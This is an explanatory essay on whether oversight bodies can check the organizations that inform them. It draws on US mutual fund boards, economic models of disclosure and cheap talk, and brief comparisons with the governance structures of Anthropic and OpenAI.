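# Can independent oversight bodies check the organization that informs them? Mutual fund boards and AI labs

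## How an overseer comes to depend on the organization it oversees

An oversight body is a board, trust or committee meant to check an organization's conduct. Some of these bodies have the right to refuse what the organization wants, but learn most of what they know from the people they are supposed to check. The boards of US mutual funds have worked this way since 1940, and economists, lawyers and regulators have spent decades studying whether, and under what conditions, they can be an effective check. Two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have more recently acquired overseers in a similar position, which raises the same question about them.

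One example is the BlackRock Global Allocation Fund, which held more than $50 billion of investors' money between 2013 and 2015. A subsidiary of BlackRock, one of the world's largest investment managers, ran the fund. Federal judge Freda Wolfson (2018) set out the facts in *In re BlackRock Mutual Funds Advisory Fee Litigation*, a case shareholders brought over the fees the subsidiary charged. The fund paid the subsidiary more than $1.2 billion over the three years. Each year, the contract for these payments needed the approval of a board of thirteen people, ten of whom had none of the ties to BlackRock that the law forbids. These ten were former chief executives, law partners and senior officials, and they met for two days every quarter. But by law, the subsidiary, which wanted the contract renewed, had to supply the information for the vote. Even the report comparing the fund's fee with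 those of similar funds reached the board through BlackRock, according to the National Law Review.

Information dependence means that an overseer gets most of what it knows from the organization it oversees. In mutual funds, it results from how the business is structured.

### How a mutual fund works

A mutual fund is a pool of securities that belongs to the investors who hold its shares. Legally, it is a company or trust with its own board. Funds usually have no employees or facilities, and Global Allocation had neither. The U.S. Supreme Court's 2010 opinion in *Jones v. Harris Assocs* explains that a separate firm, called the investment adviser, typically creates the fund, selects its directors, manages its investments and provides other services. The directors therefore join a fund whose manager is already in place.

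In return, the fund pays the adviser a yearly fee, set as a percentage of the fund's assets. Global Allocation's schedule started at 0.75% on the first $10 billion and stepped down to 0.60% on anything above $80 billion. These steps, called breakpoints, are meant to pass on to investors some of the savings that come with size. Small changes in the rate matter because one basis point (0.01 percentage points) on a $50 billion fund is $5 million a year.

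On paper, the board has strong powers over the adviser. Under the U.S. Code, an advisory contract can run for two years, then lapses unless the board or the shareholders renew it at least annually. A majority of the independent directors, those without forbidden ties to the adviser, must also approve every renewal. The board can end the contract at any time, without penalty, on no more than sixty days' notice.

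A mutual fund's board can dismiss the fund's adviser, but this power is very hard to use in practice. Justice Brennan, writing for the Supreme Court in *Burks v. Lasker* (1979), relied on a 1969 Senate report which concluded that a fund "cannot, as a practical matter sever its relationship with the adviser", because the adviser organized it and provides almost all its management. Ordinary bargaining therefore works poorly. Critics use stronger language, and *The Demise of §36(b) Litigation* (2025) describes advisory contracts as "no-bid contracts". The Independent Directors Council (IDC), which belongs to the fund industry's trade association, agrees that separation is difficult. Its *Overview of Mutual Fund Governance* compares dismissing an adviser to replacing the entire operational staff of an ordinary company, and adds that dismissal would override investors who chose the fund because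 of who manages it. The IDC concludes that directors should consider dismissal only as a last resort, as in a case of fraud.

### Why Congress relied on boards

The organizers of the first American investment company, formed in 1924, made it a corporation with a board of directors, whereas British practice favored trusts. *The Mutual Fund Board* (Palmiter, 2006) describes the consequences of that choice. Corporate law allowed a company to do business with its own sponsor as long as disinterested directors approved. An investment bank could therefore sell a fund it sponsored the securities it was bringing to market, and a brokerage firm could sell brokerage services to its own fund.

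By 1940 Congress had decided that disclosure would not cure the resulting abuses. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 had forced companies to publish facts about themselves, but insiders had kept selling worthless securities to funds and borrowing from them without repaying. The Investment Company Act of 1940 therefore gave boards a larger part in supervising the adviser. Congress could have separated funds from their advisers completely or made funds employ their own managers, and Brennan read its preference for "independent watchdogs" over these more drastic measures as a conscious choice. Palmiter finds the choice odd, since Congress had just found that boards supervised badly in the 1920s. His explanation is that somebody had to judge what management services were worth. Federal securities law avoids giving such questions to regulators or courts, and Congress doubted that investors could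 police the price themselves, so the task fell to the board.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which administers the arrangement, soon criticized it. Knickle (2013), in *The Mutual Fund's Section 15(c) Process*, summarizes the reasons the SEC gave in 1966 for the lack of real bargaining over fees. Independent directors depended on the adviser's people for guidance. They had too little time and pay for the work, and too little information, especially about the contract and the fee. In practice, they could not end the contract or even threaten to.

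Congress responded in 1970 by widening the set of personal and business ties that disqualify a director from counting as independent. It required directors to request and evaluate the information they need, and required the adviser to provide it. It also stopped allowing a shareholder vote to replace the approval of the independent directors, and gave shareholders a right to sue advisers over excessive fees. These changes did little about the last of the SEC's complaints, because it was still as hard as before for a fund to leave its adviser.

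The legal minimum for independent directors is still 40% of the board, but boards now typically have far more. In 2001 the SEC required a majority at funds that rely on its most commonly used exemptions. In 2004 it raised the figure to 75%, but a federal appeals court struck that rule down. Boards kept adding independent directors anyway. According to IDC's *Overview of Fund Governance Practices, 1994–2024* (2025), independent directors held at least three-quarters of the seats in 89% of fund complexes (families of funds under one adviser) at the end of 2024, up from 46% in 1996. These figures come from an industry body's survey, and the complexes that take part vary from year to year, but the trend is too large to be explained by changes in participation.

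It is harder to establish whether these directors are independent in spirit. Palmiter points out that a former executive of the adviser can qualify as independent after two years. Few boards seem to appoint such people, since 98% of the independent directors in the IDC survey had never worked for the fund complex. But the survey cannot detect friendships or a shared view of the business. A larger majority of independent directors also doesn't give the board any new source of facts. The average independent director in the survey served around 60 funds with combined assets of $290 billion, and nobody can follow that much money without relying heavily on the people who manage it.

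### One yearly review

The yearly approval is named after section 15(c) of the Act. The statute sets only the outline of the process, and boards have filled in the rest by custom and on lawyers' advice. *Practical Guidance for Mutual Fund Directors* (2013), from the Mutual Fund Directors Forum, a membership group for independent directors, describes the usual process.

The directors' lawyer first sends them a memorandum on their legal duties, then helps them write a formal request for information. In nearly all fund complexes, this lawyer is not the adviser's own counsel. The board may show the adviser a draft of the request so that the adviser can clear up ambiguities. This is sensible, but it also lets the adviser see the questions early and gives it a chance to influence their wording.

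**The adviser's reply.** The adviser must provide whatever is reasonably necessary to evaluate the contract. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum takes this to include relevant information that the directors didn't request, and suggests they ask whether there is anything else the board should know. The reply typically covers the services provided, the fund's performance, the adviser's costs and profits, and the fees it charges its other clients. Together with the directors' other materials, it can run to hundreds or thousands of pages, but that doesn't mean the information is complete. A director can question a figure in the file but will have trouble noticing one that the adviser left out, and only the adviser can calculate its profit on the fund.

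Directors compare the fund's returns with a market benchmark and with similar funds, and its fee with what other advisers charge. These comparisons are only partly outside evidence, because somebody has to choose the similar funds. In the BlackRock case, shareholders disputed whether the funds in the report were a fair measure. Even if the funds were perfectly chosen, their fees might not come from genuine bargaining either, and the U.S. Supreme Court warned judges not to rely too heavily on such comparisons for this reason. If every board approves a fee close to the average, there is no pressure on the average itself to fall.

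The fees the adviser charges clients who can leave may be more informative. BlackRock charged the two funds in the lawsuit more than double what it received for managing money in funds that other firms sponsored. Such gaps can have innocent explanations, since running a whole fund involves more work than picking its investments. The shareholders lost at trial in 2019. *Court Rules in BlackRock's Favor in Excessive Fee Trial* (2019), by BlackRock's own law firm, Skadden, reports that they failed to prove the fee was so disproportionate that arm's-length negotiation could not have produced it.

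After follow-up questions and a discussion with the adviser, the independent directors meet without anyone from the adviser, generally with their lawyer present. Some boards make this a standing rule. The independent trustees of the Morningstar funds, for example, always meet privately when they consider the adviser's contract. A private session lets directors voice doubts they might keep to themselves in front of management and find out whether colleagues share them, though it brings in no new facts.

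A majority of the independent directors must vote in person to approve the advisory contract, at a meeting called for that purpose. The SEC relaxed the in-person rule during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a third of the fund complexes in the IDC survey still reported relying on that relief. The fund must then tell its shareholders why the board approved the contract, covering such matters as performance, the adviser's profits and economies of scale.

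Directors do have sources other than the adviser. They choose the fund's auditor. Under a 2003 SEC rule, they also appoint a chief compliance officer, whom only they can dismiss and who must meet them privately at least once a year. Yet many of these officers also work for the adviser. According to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum, an officer with no tie to the adviser may be more objective, but one who works inside the firm may depend less on others there to find out what is going on. Almost any attempt to give an overseer its own source of information involves the same trade-off.

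### Four features, and what counts as a check

Overseers of this kind differ in what they can refuse, how they get information, who selects them and who pays them. A fund board can refuse by voting against its contract with the adviser, and it gets its information mainly from the file the adviser provides.

The adviser's influence over who sits on the board is more contested. Palmiter stresses that the adviser picks the first board and vets later candidates, and that in more than sixty years nobody had put up a rival slate. The industry answers that sitting independent directors now nominate their successors and that an adviser cannot remove a director. Both descriptions can be true of the same board at different times. The adviser chooses the first directors, who then choose their successors, so the adviser's influence may fade even if no director defies it.

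There is a similar dispute over pay. Palmiter says directors depend on the adviser for their compensation, whereas IDC says independent directors set it themselves. Even if they do, a well-paid seat gives a director a reason to avoid trouble, and it takes statistical evidence to tell whether that affects the fees investors pay.

Oversight has to be judged by its outcomes, because none of these features shows whether it works. An overseer exerts a real check when the organization does something different from what it would have done without one. The clearest case is an outright refusal. Boards very rarely dismiss an adviser, but IDC says that directors often obtain new breakpoints, temporary fee waivers, outright fee cuts, or a new portfolio manager during the review. Suppose an adviser asks to keep its fee unchanged, the directors press it, and it comes back with a lower one that the board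 approves unanimously. The record shows only another approval, but investors pay less. Concessions won before a vote therefore count as a check, and so would a lower opening proposal from an adviser that expected resistance.

The same test excludes changes that exist only on paper. In 2014 a new fee schedule for Equity Dividend, the other BlackRock fund in the lawsuit, lowered the asset level above which the rate dropped to 0.49% from $35 billion to $30 billion. The fund held between $20 billion and $30 billion throughout the period, so the change saved its investors nothing in those years, though it might have later if the fund had grown. Even real fee cuts may not be the board's doing, because advisers compete for investors and some would have cut their fees without prompting from a board. IDC does not say how many concessions there were, and its claim cannot establish how much of the credit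 belongs to directors.

### Two overseers at AI companies

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of those directors. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. To judge whether Anthropic is keeping to its purpose, the trustees need to know what its models can do and how well its safeguards work, and most of the people who know these things work for Anthropic.

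At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the commercial company and can remove them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. This power to refuse is comparable to a fund board's vote, and, as with fund boards, much of the evidence originates with the company's own staff. The committee may be worse placed than a fund board in one respect. A fund director can compare a fee, however imperfectly, with those of thousands of other funds, but a model more capable than any before it has few close comparisons.

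## What formal models predict when the overseen party supplies the information

Economists have studied this kind of dependence with simple mathematical models. They start with assumptions about what each side wants and knows, then work out what each would do if both reasoned correctly about the other. Four such models, published between 1981 and 2007, apply to overseers who learn from the organization they oversee. None is specifically about mutual funds or AI companies, so the models need some adapting to fit these cases.

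### Who really decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look identical at first. One of the paper's examples is a board of directors and its management, and the superior can stand for any overseer. Each side can put effort into learning what the projects are worth, and it learns either everything or nothing. An informed overseer picks the project it likes best, whatever the organization proposes. An uninformed overseer accepts the proposal because it prefers that project to none and might choose a much worse one on its own.

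Suppose the overseer has the formal right to decide every case, but its own investigation succeeds with probability 0.1 and the organization's with probability 0.8. The overseer then makes an informed choice, and so has real authority, in only 10% of cases. In the other 90% it relies on the organization, whose proposal decides 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of all cases. In the remaining 18% neither is informed and nothing goes ahead.

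How much this matters depends on how often the same project is best for both sides, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence. If that is true half the time, an uninformed overseer would have replaced half of the proposals it accepts, or 36% of all cases, had it known more. It overrules the organization only when both are informed and they disagree, which happens in 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4% of cases. An outsider may count even fewer refusals because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, a subordinate who expects a refusal won't propose the project at all. A count of overrulings therefore needs correcting for this self-censorship.

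An overseer that investigates more may gain little, or even lose. In the example, the overseer gets on average 46% of the value of its favorite project. If it doubles its chance of success to 0.2 and nothing else changes, this rises to 52%, before subtracting the cost of the extra work. But the organization then has less reason to investigate, because the overseer is more likely to overrule it. If the organization's chance of success fell from 0.8 to below 0.65, the overseer would be worse off than before. Aghion and Tirole limit this effect to cases where somebody has to discover what the good options are. Closer checking improves behavior when both sides know in advance what misconduct looks like, as with embezzlement. Overcharging a fund seems closer to embezzlement, while finding out what a new AI model can do seems closer to discovering the good options.

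The uninformed overseer's weakness also depends on assuming that it prefers any serious proposal to none. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a project that would harm the overseer, and let the organization prove facts about the projects. The overseer can then refuse everything until the organization proves that its proposal isn't the harmful one. It still may not get its favorite project, but its formal power is useful even when it knows nothing about the projects. This works only if the overseer can accept the consequences of refusing. A fund board that refuses to renew the advisory contract loses the firm that runs the fund, whereas a committee that holds back an AI model leaves the company with the products it already sells.

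The default matters too. In the formal model, nothing happens when nobody is informed, but a real fund keeps paying its adviser while the directors are unsure, and an AI company that has looked for dangers and found none may want to release its model.

Aghion and Tirole also work out what happens when an overseer has too much to do or too little time. An overseer who watches many subordinates learns less about each, which is a concern for directors who serve dozens of funds. If investigating a product means delaying it, the overseer will investigate less the shorter the product's useful life, and may approve it without checking at all. An AI model that competitors will soon match has a short useful life in this sense. The organization might also hold back an unwelcome proposal until time is short, though Aghion and Tirole suggest, without proving it, that a late proposal could itself arouse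 suspicion.

### What an overseer can learn from claims it cannot check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, ask how much an informed party can credibly communicate when its interests differ from the listener's. In the version that became standard, lying carries no penalty and the listener can't check anything, which economists call "cheap talk". Their general result is that the informed party reveals only a range containing the truth, and that the ranges can be narrower when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof that such outcomes exist and repaired it, so the theorem stands.

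*Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides (Jiang, 2025), solves the simplest case, which translates easily to a fund board setting a fee between 0 and 1. The fee that the adviser's services justify, m, is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and only the adviser knows it. The board wants the fee to equal m, and the adviser wants it to equal m + b, where b is the adviser's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual fee and the one it wants.

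Let the bias be 0.1. The adviser can't credibly report an exact figure, because if the board believed it, the adviser would add 0.1. Suppose instead that it reports only whether m is below or above some cutoff a. The board responds with the middle of the reported range, which is a/2 for a low report and (1 + a)/2 for a high one. An adviser whose m lies exactly at the cutoff must find the two fees equally attractive, or advisers close to the cutoff would gain by sending the wrong report. That adviser wants a + 0.1, so this must lie halfway between the two fees:

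a + 0.1 = (1 + 2a)/4, which gives a = 0.3.

The board therefore learns only whether the justified fee is below or above 0.3, and sets the fee at 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser whose justified fee is 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both.

In general, the cutoff between two reports is 1/2 − 2b. At a bias of 0.25 the cutoff reaches zero, so the adviser would always give the high report and the board would learn nothing. Three credible reports are possible only if the bias is below 1/12, and N reports only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Jiang also gives the board's average loss when there are N possible reports, which is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. If the board instead lets the adviser choose the fee, its loss is b². The table applies these formulas, with losses scaled so that a board deciding with no information loses 100. The last column shows the board's loss when the adviser chooses the fee.

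| Adviser's bias | Number of credible reports | Loss if the board listens, then decides | Loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 37 | 12 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 73 | 48 |
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 100 | 75 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 100 | 108 |

When the adviser's bias is below about 0.29, the board does better by deferring to the adviser than by listening and then deciding for itself. Aghion and Tirole similarly find that an uninformed superior sensibly accepts what a subordinate proposes. A board that approves everything may therefore be deciding as well as it can with what it knows, and still be doing far worse than a well-informed board would.

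The reports in the example also differ in precision. The low report covers less than a third of the range and the high report covers the rest, so the board learns more when the adviser admits something against its own interest. Jiang describes a related result from Morgan and Stocken's 2003 study of stock recommendations. When investors aren't sure whether an analyst shares their interests, the analyst can credibly pass on bad news about a stock, but not good news.

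These figures describe the best outcome the two sides can reach. The board could also ignore the adviser, in which case the adviser would have no reason to say anything useful. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk* (2024), both sides prefer the more informative outcome when losses take this squared form. The adviser is also worse off when the board can't believe it, so it would gain from a way to prove what it knows.

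### Facts the overseer can verify

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman whose claims about a product can be verified. He has several pieces of data about the product and earns more when the customer buys more. He can withhold data but can't misreport it, perhaps because the customer can test the product. Milgrom proves that the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase.

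To see why, suppose each fund's adviser has a study scoring its services from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely, and boards pay more for better services. If boards treated silence as an average score of 5.5, every adviser with a 6 or more would show the study. Silence would then mean a score of 5 or less, with an average of 3, so advisers with a 4 or 5 would show theirs too. The average among silent advisers would drop to 2, so those with a 3 would show theirs, and then those with a 2. Only an adviser with a 1 has nothing to gain from showing the study, so a board can infer that a silent adviser scored 1.

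Milgrom's own proof is shorter. An adviser that can always show the evidence will never let the board believe something less favorable than the truth. The board's beliefs must also be right on average, so if they are never less favorable than the truth, they can never be more favorable either.

This works only if the adviser loses something by staying silent. If the board will renew the contract at the same fee whatever it hears, the adviser can keep a poor score to itself. The board must also know that the study exists. Milgrom acknowledges that his proof assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he does not explore the case where the buyer can't.

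Suppose instead that half of all advisers never did a study and can't prove that they didn't. Out of twenty equally likely cases, ten have no study and an average quality of 5.5, and the other ten have studies, one for each score from 1 to 10. If advisers with scores of 1 to 4 stay silent, silence covers fourteen cases, with an average quality of (55 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/14, or about 4.6. An adviser with a 4 does better by staying silent and one with a 5 does better by speaking, so neither has a reason to change. The board never sees the four worst scores. It is right to be suspicious of silence, but it can't tell whether a silent adviser got a terrible score or never did a study.

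If the board knew that nine advisers in ten had done a study, only scores of 1 and 2 would stay hidden. An overseer can therefore benefit from knowing which studies exist before it reads any of them. A fund adviser's legal duty to inform the board makes concealment riskier, but the directors may still not know what to ask for.

Disclosure can also fail when there is more information than the overseer can absorb. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman may then report just the most favorable ones. An overseer with time for five test results out of twenty would see the best five. It could infer that the other fifteen were no better than the worst of those five, but not whether they were mediocre or disastrous. It would do better to choose the five itself, even at random.

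### Why a stricter board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, working paper 2005, journal article 2007) adds that boards advise as well as monitor. A chief executive who tells the board more gets better advice, but a better-informed board is also more likely to interfere. The executive values control, partly because losing it can weaken their authority over subordinates.

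In the model, shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something about the company's options and decides whether to tell the board. The board gathers some information of its own and chooses how closely to monitor. If the monitoring succeeds, the board picks the project. Otherwise the executive picks it, with the board's advice. Independent directors monitor harder because their careers don't depend on the executive. But once the board is independent enough, the executive stops sharing information.

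A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that keeping control is worth 10 to the executive, and that good advice adds 2. Telling a friendly board the facts raises its chance of taking over the decision from 5% to 15%. The executive's expected payoff rises from 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 to 0.85 × 12 = 10.2, so the executive shares them. With a strict board, the same disclosure raises the chance of a takeover from 20% to 50%. The expected payoff falls from 8 to 6, so the executive stays quiet. The strict board therefore intervenes only slightly more often than the friendly one (20% of the time rather than 15%), and without the facts.

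Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders may sometimes be better off with a friendlier board. They find no such drawback to independence when one board advises and another monitors, as in some European countries, because the executive can then seek advice without helping the monitor. They suggest that a committee such as the audit committee can provide some of this separation within a single board.

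The argument seems weaker for fund boards, because their yearly review is mainly monitoring and the adviser has a legal duty to answer. It applies better to information that is hard to compel, such as early doubts or a frank opinion. Adams and Ferreira also leave out contracts that would punish an executive for withholding information, partly on the grounds that directors may not know what information they need. The same problem undermines full disclosure in Milgrom's model.

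Aghion and Tirole reach a similar result in a model where the overseer has no advisory role. An organization with a 0.8 chance of success shares information that would help the overseer investigate only if it expects the overseer's decision to give it at least 80% of its best outcome. So if their interests differ enough, the organization may also withhold information from an overseer who never gives advice.

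However, *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, a later model built on cheap talk, finds that powerful chief executives who nominate their own directors may want more monitoring than shareholders do, so an executive would not always avoid a strict board. Researchers have also tested on real companies whether independence helps less when information is harder to get.

### What the models imply together

A second source of information can change what an overseer should do, but only if it's precise enough. In the fee example with a bias of 0.1, the board's loss is 37 if it listens to the adviser and then decides, and 12 if it defers. Suppose the board can learn from an outside source only whether the justified fee is in the upper or lower half of the range. Its loss is 25 if it relies on that source alone and 18 if it also uses the adviser's reports. Both are still above 12, so the board should defer.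 If the source can identify the right quarter of the range, the loss falls to 6 and the board should make its own decision, even though the source is still much less precise than the adviser, who knows the exact figure.

A source that only reveals which studies exist would also help, because overseers would have more reason to be suspicious when the organization doesn't report a study's results. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could in principle do both jobs. The main drawback, according to Aghion and Tirole, is that the organization may investigate less if it expects others to overrule it.

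Verifiable evidence is more useful than assurances because an overseer can learn from it even when the organization has different interests. An organization may be so biased that the overseer learns nothing from its unverifiable claims, which economists call cheap talk, but it may still fully disclose facts the overseer can check. This favors asking an AI company for its test results and the list of tests it ran, rather than for its opinion that a model is safe. But some of what an overseer most needs to know is a forecast or a judgment, which nobody can verify when the decision is made.

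In all the models of cheap talk and voluntary disclosure, communication is easier when the two sides' interests are closer, but it matters whose interests change. Paying an adviser in a way that rewards good results for investors reduces its bias without changing the board's aims. Choosing directors who sympathize with the adviser also brings the two sides closer, but those directors may then accept a fee that investors wouldn't want. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overseer also investigates less when it trusts the organization more. The models therefore don't settle how independent an overseer should be. They do suggest that independence is worth more to an overseer with its own means of getting information, since it loses less when the organization stops sharing what it knows.

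All four models simplify the information problem. Real organizations can lie, but they risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this middle ground between cheap talk and facts that nobody can misreport. An organization can also choose what to find out. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015), the informed party decides what to learn at a cost, and it passes on everything it learns because it has no reason to acquire details that the listener wouldn't believe. An overseer of such an organization could receive complete and honest reports and still miss a danger because nobody had looked for it.

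The models cover the overseer's own motives in less detail. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) notes that people usually worry about directors who side with management, but some chief executives think their boards are too aggressive and mainly protect their own reputations. It cites the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive as an extreme case of antagonism between a board and a chief executive. Directors who care about their reputations might refuse too much in public and too little in private, regardless of what they know.

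The models also treat the organization as a single person who either knows something or doesn't. A real company employs engineers, lawyers and compliance staff who know different things and sometimes disagree. An overseer that can question several of them separately may notice where their accounts conflict, even if all its information comes from inside the company.

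## How often fund boards refuse to renew the adviser's contract

Fund boards almost never refuse to renew an advisory contract. Morley and Curtis (2010), in *Taking Exit Rights Seriously*, say they are certain that only a handful of boards have ever fired a fund's managers, although boards had been reviewing these contracts for seventy years. The fund industry doesn't dispute that dismissals are rare, but it disagrees with its critics about why they are rare and whether boards get results for investors in other ways.

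### What the counts include

No official register of refusals exists, so Morley and Curtis asked people who worked in the industry. The interviewees remembered only two significant conflicts between a board and an adviser, both in the 1990s, and shareholders sided with the adviser both times. They probably missed some smaller cases. Financial Planning's *Fund Board Fires its Second Adviser* describes a board that dismissed two managers in turn, which the interviewees didn't mention. But a fund lawyer quoted in that article called such terminations "pretty rare".

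The economist Camelia Kuhnen gives a much higher figure. In her data, almost 30% of funds changed managers between 1993 and 2002, and close to 16% did so in 2001 alone. According to Morley and Curtis, Kuhnen didn't separate the reasons for these changes and apparently treated them all as dismissals by boards. They think that in most cases one management firm sold its funds to another and the boards went along with it.

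The Mutual Fund Directors Forum explains that a merger or acquisition involving an adviser can end the advisory contract automatically, and the board and shareholders must then approve a new one. The fund's records then show a new contract and perhaps a new manager, which is easy to mistake for a board's refusal to renew. The timing of the changes in Kuhnen's data also fits mergers. If the two percentages describe roughly the same funds, about half of those that changed managers in the decade did so in a single year. A few large mergers could easily cause that, but it would be strange for so many boards to refuse renewal at once.

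Morley and Curtis also argue that real conflicts would be publicly visible, because shareholders have to vote on a new manager. This is convincing for open fights but less so for quiet ones. An adviser that expects to lose its contract may prefer to sell the business or resign, which would look to outsiders like an ordinary sale or departure. When the Japan Fund changed managers in 2002, for example, press reports suggested that the board had fired them, but people in the industry told Morley and Curtis that the managers may have left by choice. The number of forced departures is uncertain, but it is probably far closer to a handful than to 30% of funds.

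Boards more often take part in replacing sub-advisers, the outside firms that some advisers hire to pick a fund's investments. This is much easier because the main adviser keeps its own contract and the SEC allows many fund groups to change sub-advisers without a shareholder vote. The Independent Directors Council says a dissatisfied board can urge the adviser to hire a new sub-adviser, but it gives no numbers. Such a change can help investors, but it isn't a refusal to renew the adviser's own contract, and the adviser may often want it as much as the board does.

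There seems to be no comparable count for the 2020s, but regulators still rely on the yearly vote. In March 2023, Cohen wrote in *SEC Probes Fund Section 15(c) Process* that the SEC's staff seemed to be turning to fund directors to pressure advisers with poor returns or high fees.

### The criticism from 1966 to Buffett

The SEC's *Implications of Investment Company Growth* (1966), the study behind the complaints that Congress responded to in 1970, explained why a capable director might never vote against an adviser. The adviser employed the people who ran the fund and in some cases kept all the fund's records. Directors often needed the support of every independent board member to replace the adviser, and even then it might wage an expensive campaign for shareholders' votes. The SEC concluded that dismissal was "a wholly unrealistic alternative in negotiations over advisory fees". Directors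 therefore couldn't break off talks and ask someone else for a price, as an ordinary buyer can.

The SEC's main evidence was the fees themselves. Most funds paid a flat 0.50% of assets a year, however large they grew, although managing a fund ten times the size doesn't cost ten times as much. Some advisers had lowered their rates voluntarily. Chemical Fund, for example, paid 0.44% in 1956 and 0.35% in 1960, because its contract set lower rates on assets above $75 million. But most advisers had not, and the SEC found that most funds' fees had moved away from the standard rate only under pressure from outside the boardroom, from a critical Wharton School report and a wave of lawsuits. Shareholders had brought more than fifty suits against eighteen advisers since 1959, and most ended in settlements that reduced future fees somewhat.

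The boards' approvals could even make fees harder to challenge in court. Shareholders lost all three cases that went to a full judgment. In the Chemical Fund case, the court gave weight to the fact that directors without ties to the adviser had approved the fee every year. In another case, shareholders had ratified the contract, so the plaintiffs had to prove that no sensible businessperson would have thought the fee a fair exchange. The SEC wanted Congress to require reasonable fees and to make clear that approval by directors or shareholders would not weaken that standard.

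Warren Buffett made a similar complaint in his *2002 Shareholder Letter* to Berkshire Hathaway's investors. He thought fund directors had only two important jobs, finding the best possible manager and negotiating the lowest possible fee, and had failed at both for 62 years. Year after year, each fund's directors chose its existing manager. Buffett believed they would consider other managers if the money were their own.

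The constant renewals don't prove this, because a board that has a good manager should also renew its contract every year. Buffett's stronger evidence is what happens when one management company buys another. The directors of the acquired firm's funds decide that the buyer is the best manager available, although they could have hired it in any earlier year. According to Buffett, they could also have hired it for less, because the buyer now has to recover the purchase price from the fees. Directors who were really comparing managers would be unlikely to change their first choice on the day of the sale.

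Buffett returned to the subject after the trading scandals of 2003, in which some fund companies had let favored clients profit at other investors' expense. Investment Executive's *Buffett scolds fund company directors* reports him saying that none of the boards of the "looted funds" had fired the management company. One company was up for sale, and Buffett asked why its funds' directors didn't sign a contract directly with the bidder they liked best. Keeping an adviser after fraud is harder for boards to explain than keeping one after poor performance, because even the industry accepts that fraud can justify dismissal.

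### The industry's reply

The industry argues that investors have already chosen the manager, so a board that dismissed the manager would be overruling them. In *Mutual Fund Independent Directors*, a paper published by the industry's trade association, Phillips (2003) writes that investors decide whether to use a professional adviser, pick an investment objective and strategy, and then choose from many similar funds the one whose manager they think is best and whose cost they accept.

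Phillips also objects that Buffett's list of directors' duties is too short. Directors approve and monitor dealings between the fund and its adviser's affiliates, oversee how the fund values its securities, and approve rules on employees' personal trading. Phillips credits this work for the funds' clean record, noting that only two of the SEC's enforcement actions in 2002 involved funds or their advisers, compared with 163 against other companies over false financial statements. The paper came out in August 2003, shortly before the trading scandals exposed misconduct that the authorities hadn't yet found. Boards may still prevent some misconduct, but a low number of enforcement cases is weak evidence that they do.

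The Independent Directors Council regards dismissing the adviser as a last resort and stresses that it would be costly and disruptive. The SEC said much the same in 1966, and added that many shareholders may have invested because of the adviser's reputation. The SEC and the industry largely agree on the facts, but the SEC concluded that directors couldn't bargain effectively, whereas the industry says they bargain by other means.

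The argument from investors' choice is weaker when another company buys the fund's manager. Investors who picked the fund for its manager did not pick the buyer, so their choice gives directors no reason to accept the buyer automatically. The argument also applies less to fees. An investor may have accepted a 1% fee when the fund was small without agreeing that the adviser should keep all the savings as the fund grew.

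#### What boards win in negotiation

Boards can win breakpoints, waivers and fee cuts, and can also press the adviser to spend more on research, close a fund or merge it with another, according to the Independent Directors Council. A count of refusals does not include these concessions.

Palmiter describes a case from 2005, when the fund group AIM proposed to cut its fees by $17 million. The independent directors demanded another $3 million, and management agreed. This was a real check if AIM would otherwise have kept the money, but it was a small one. AIM's funds held $64 billion and brought in $742 million a year, or about $116 for every $10,000 invested. The additional $3 million came to about 47 cents for every $10,000.

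The board may not deserve credit for the first $17 million. AIM and an affiliate had recently agreed to reduce fees by $75 million over five years to settle charges connected with the trading scandals. If the proposed cut included some of that reduction, law enforcement rather than the board obtained that part for investors.

Fees do change fairly often. *Why Do Mutual Fund Advisory Contracts Change?*, a 2011 study of equity funds by Jerold Warner and Joanna Wu, found both increases and decreases, typically by more than a quarter of the old rate. Increases tended to follow strong performance, while decreases tended to follow growth in the fund's assets but not extremely poor performance. This suggests that investors often do get a share of the savings from size, which the SEC had found lacking in 1966. But the study gives little sign that boards use fees to punish bad managers. The pattern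 alone also doesn't show whether directors demanded the cuts or advisers offered them to attract more investors.

### Why investors put little pressure on boards

Directors might bargain harder if investors demanded it, but Morley and Curtis argue that investors almost never will, because leaving is so easy. A shareholder of an ordinary company has to find a buyer for the shares, and the price already reflects what the market expects of the company. A mutual fund buys back its own shares at net asset value, which is the investor's proportional part of what the fund's holdings are worth that day. High future fees don't lower that price.

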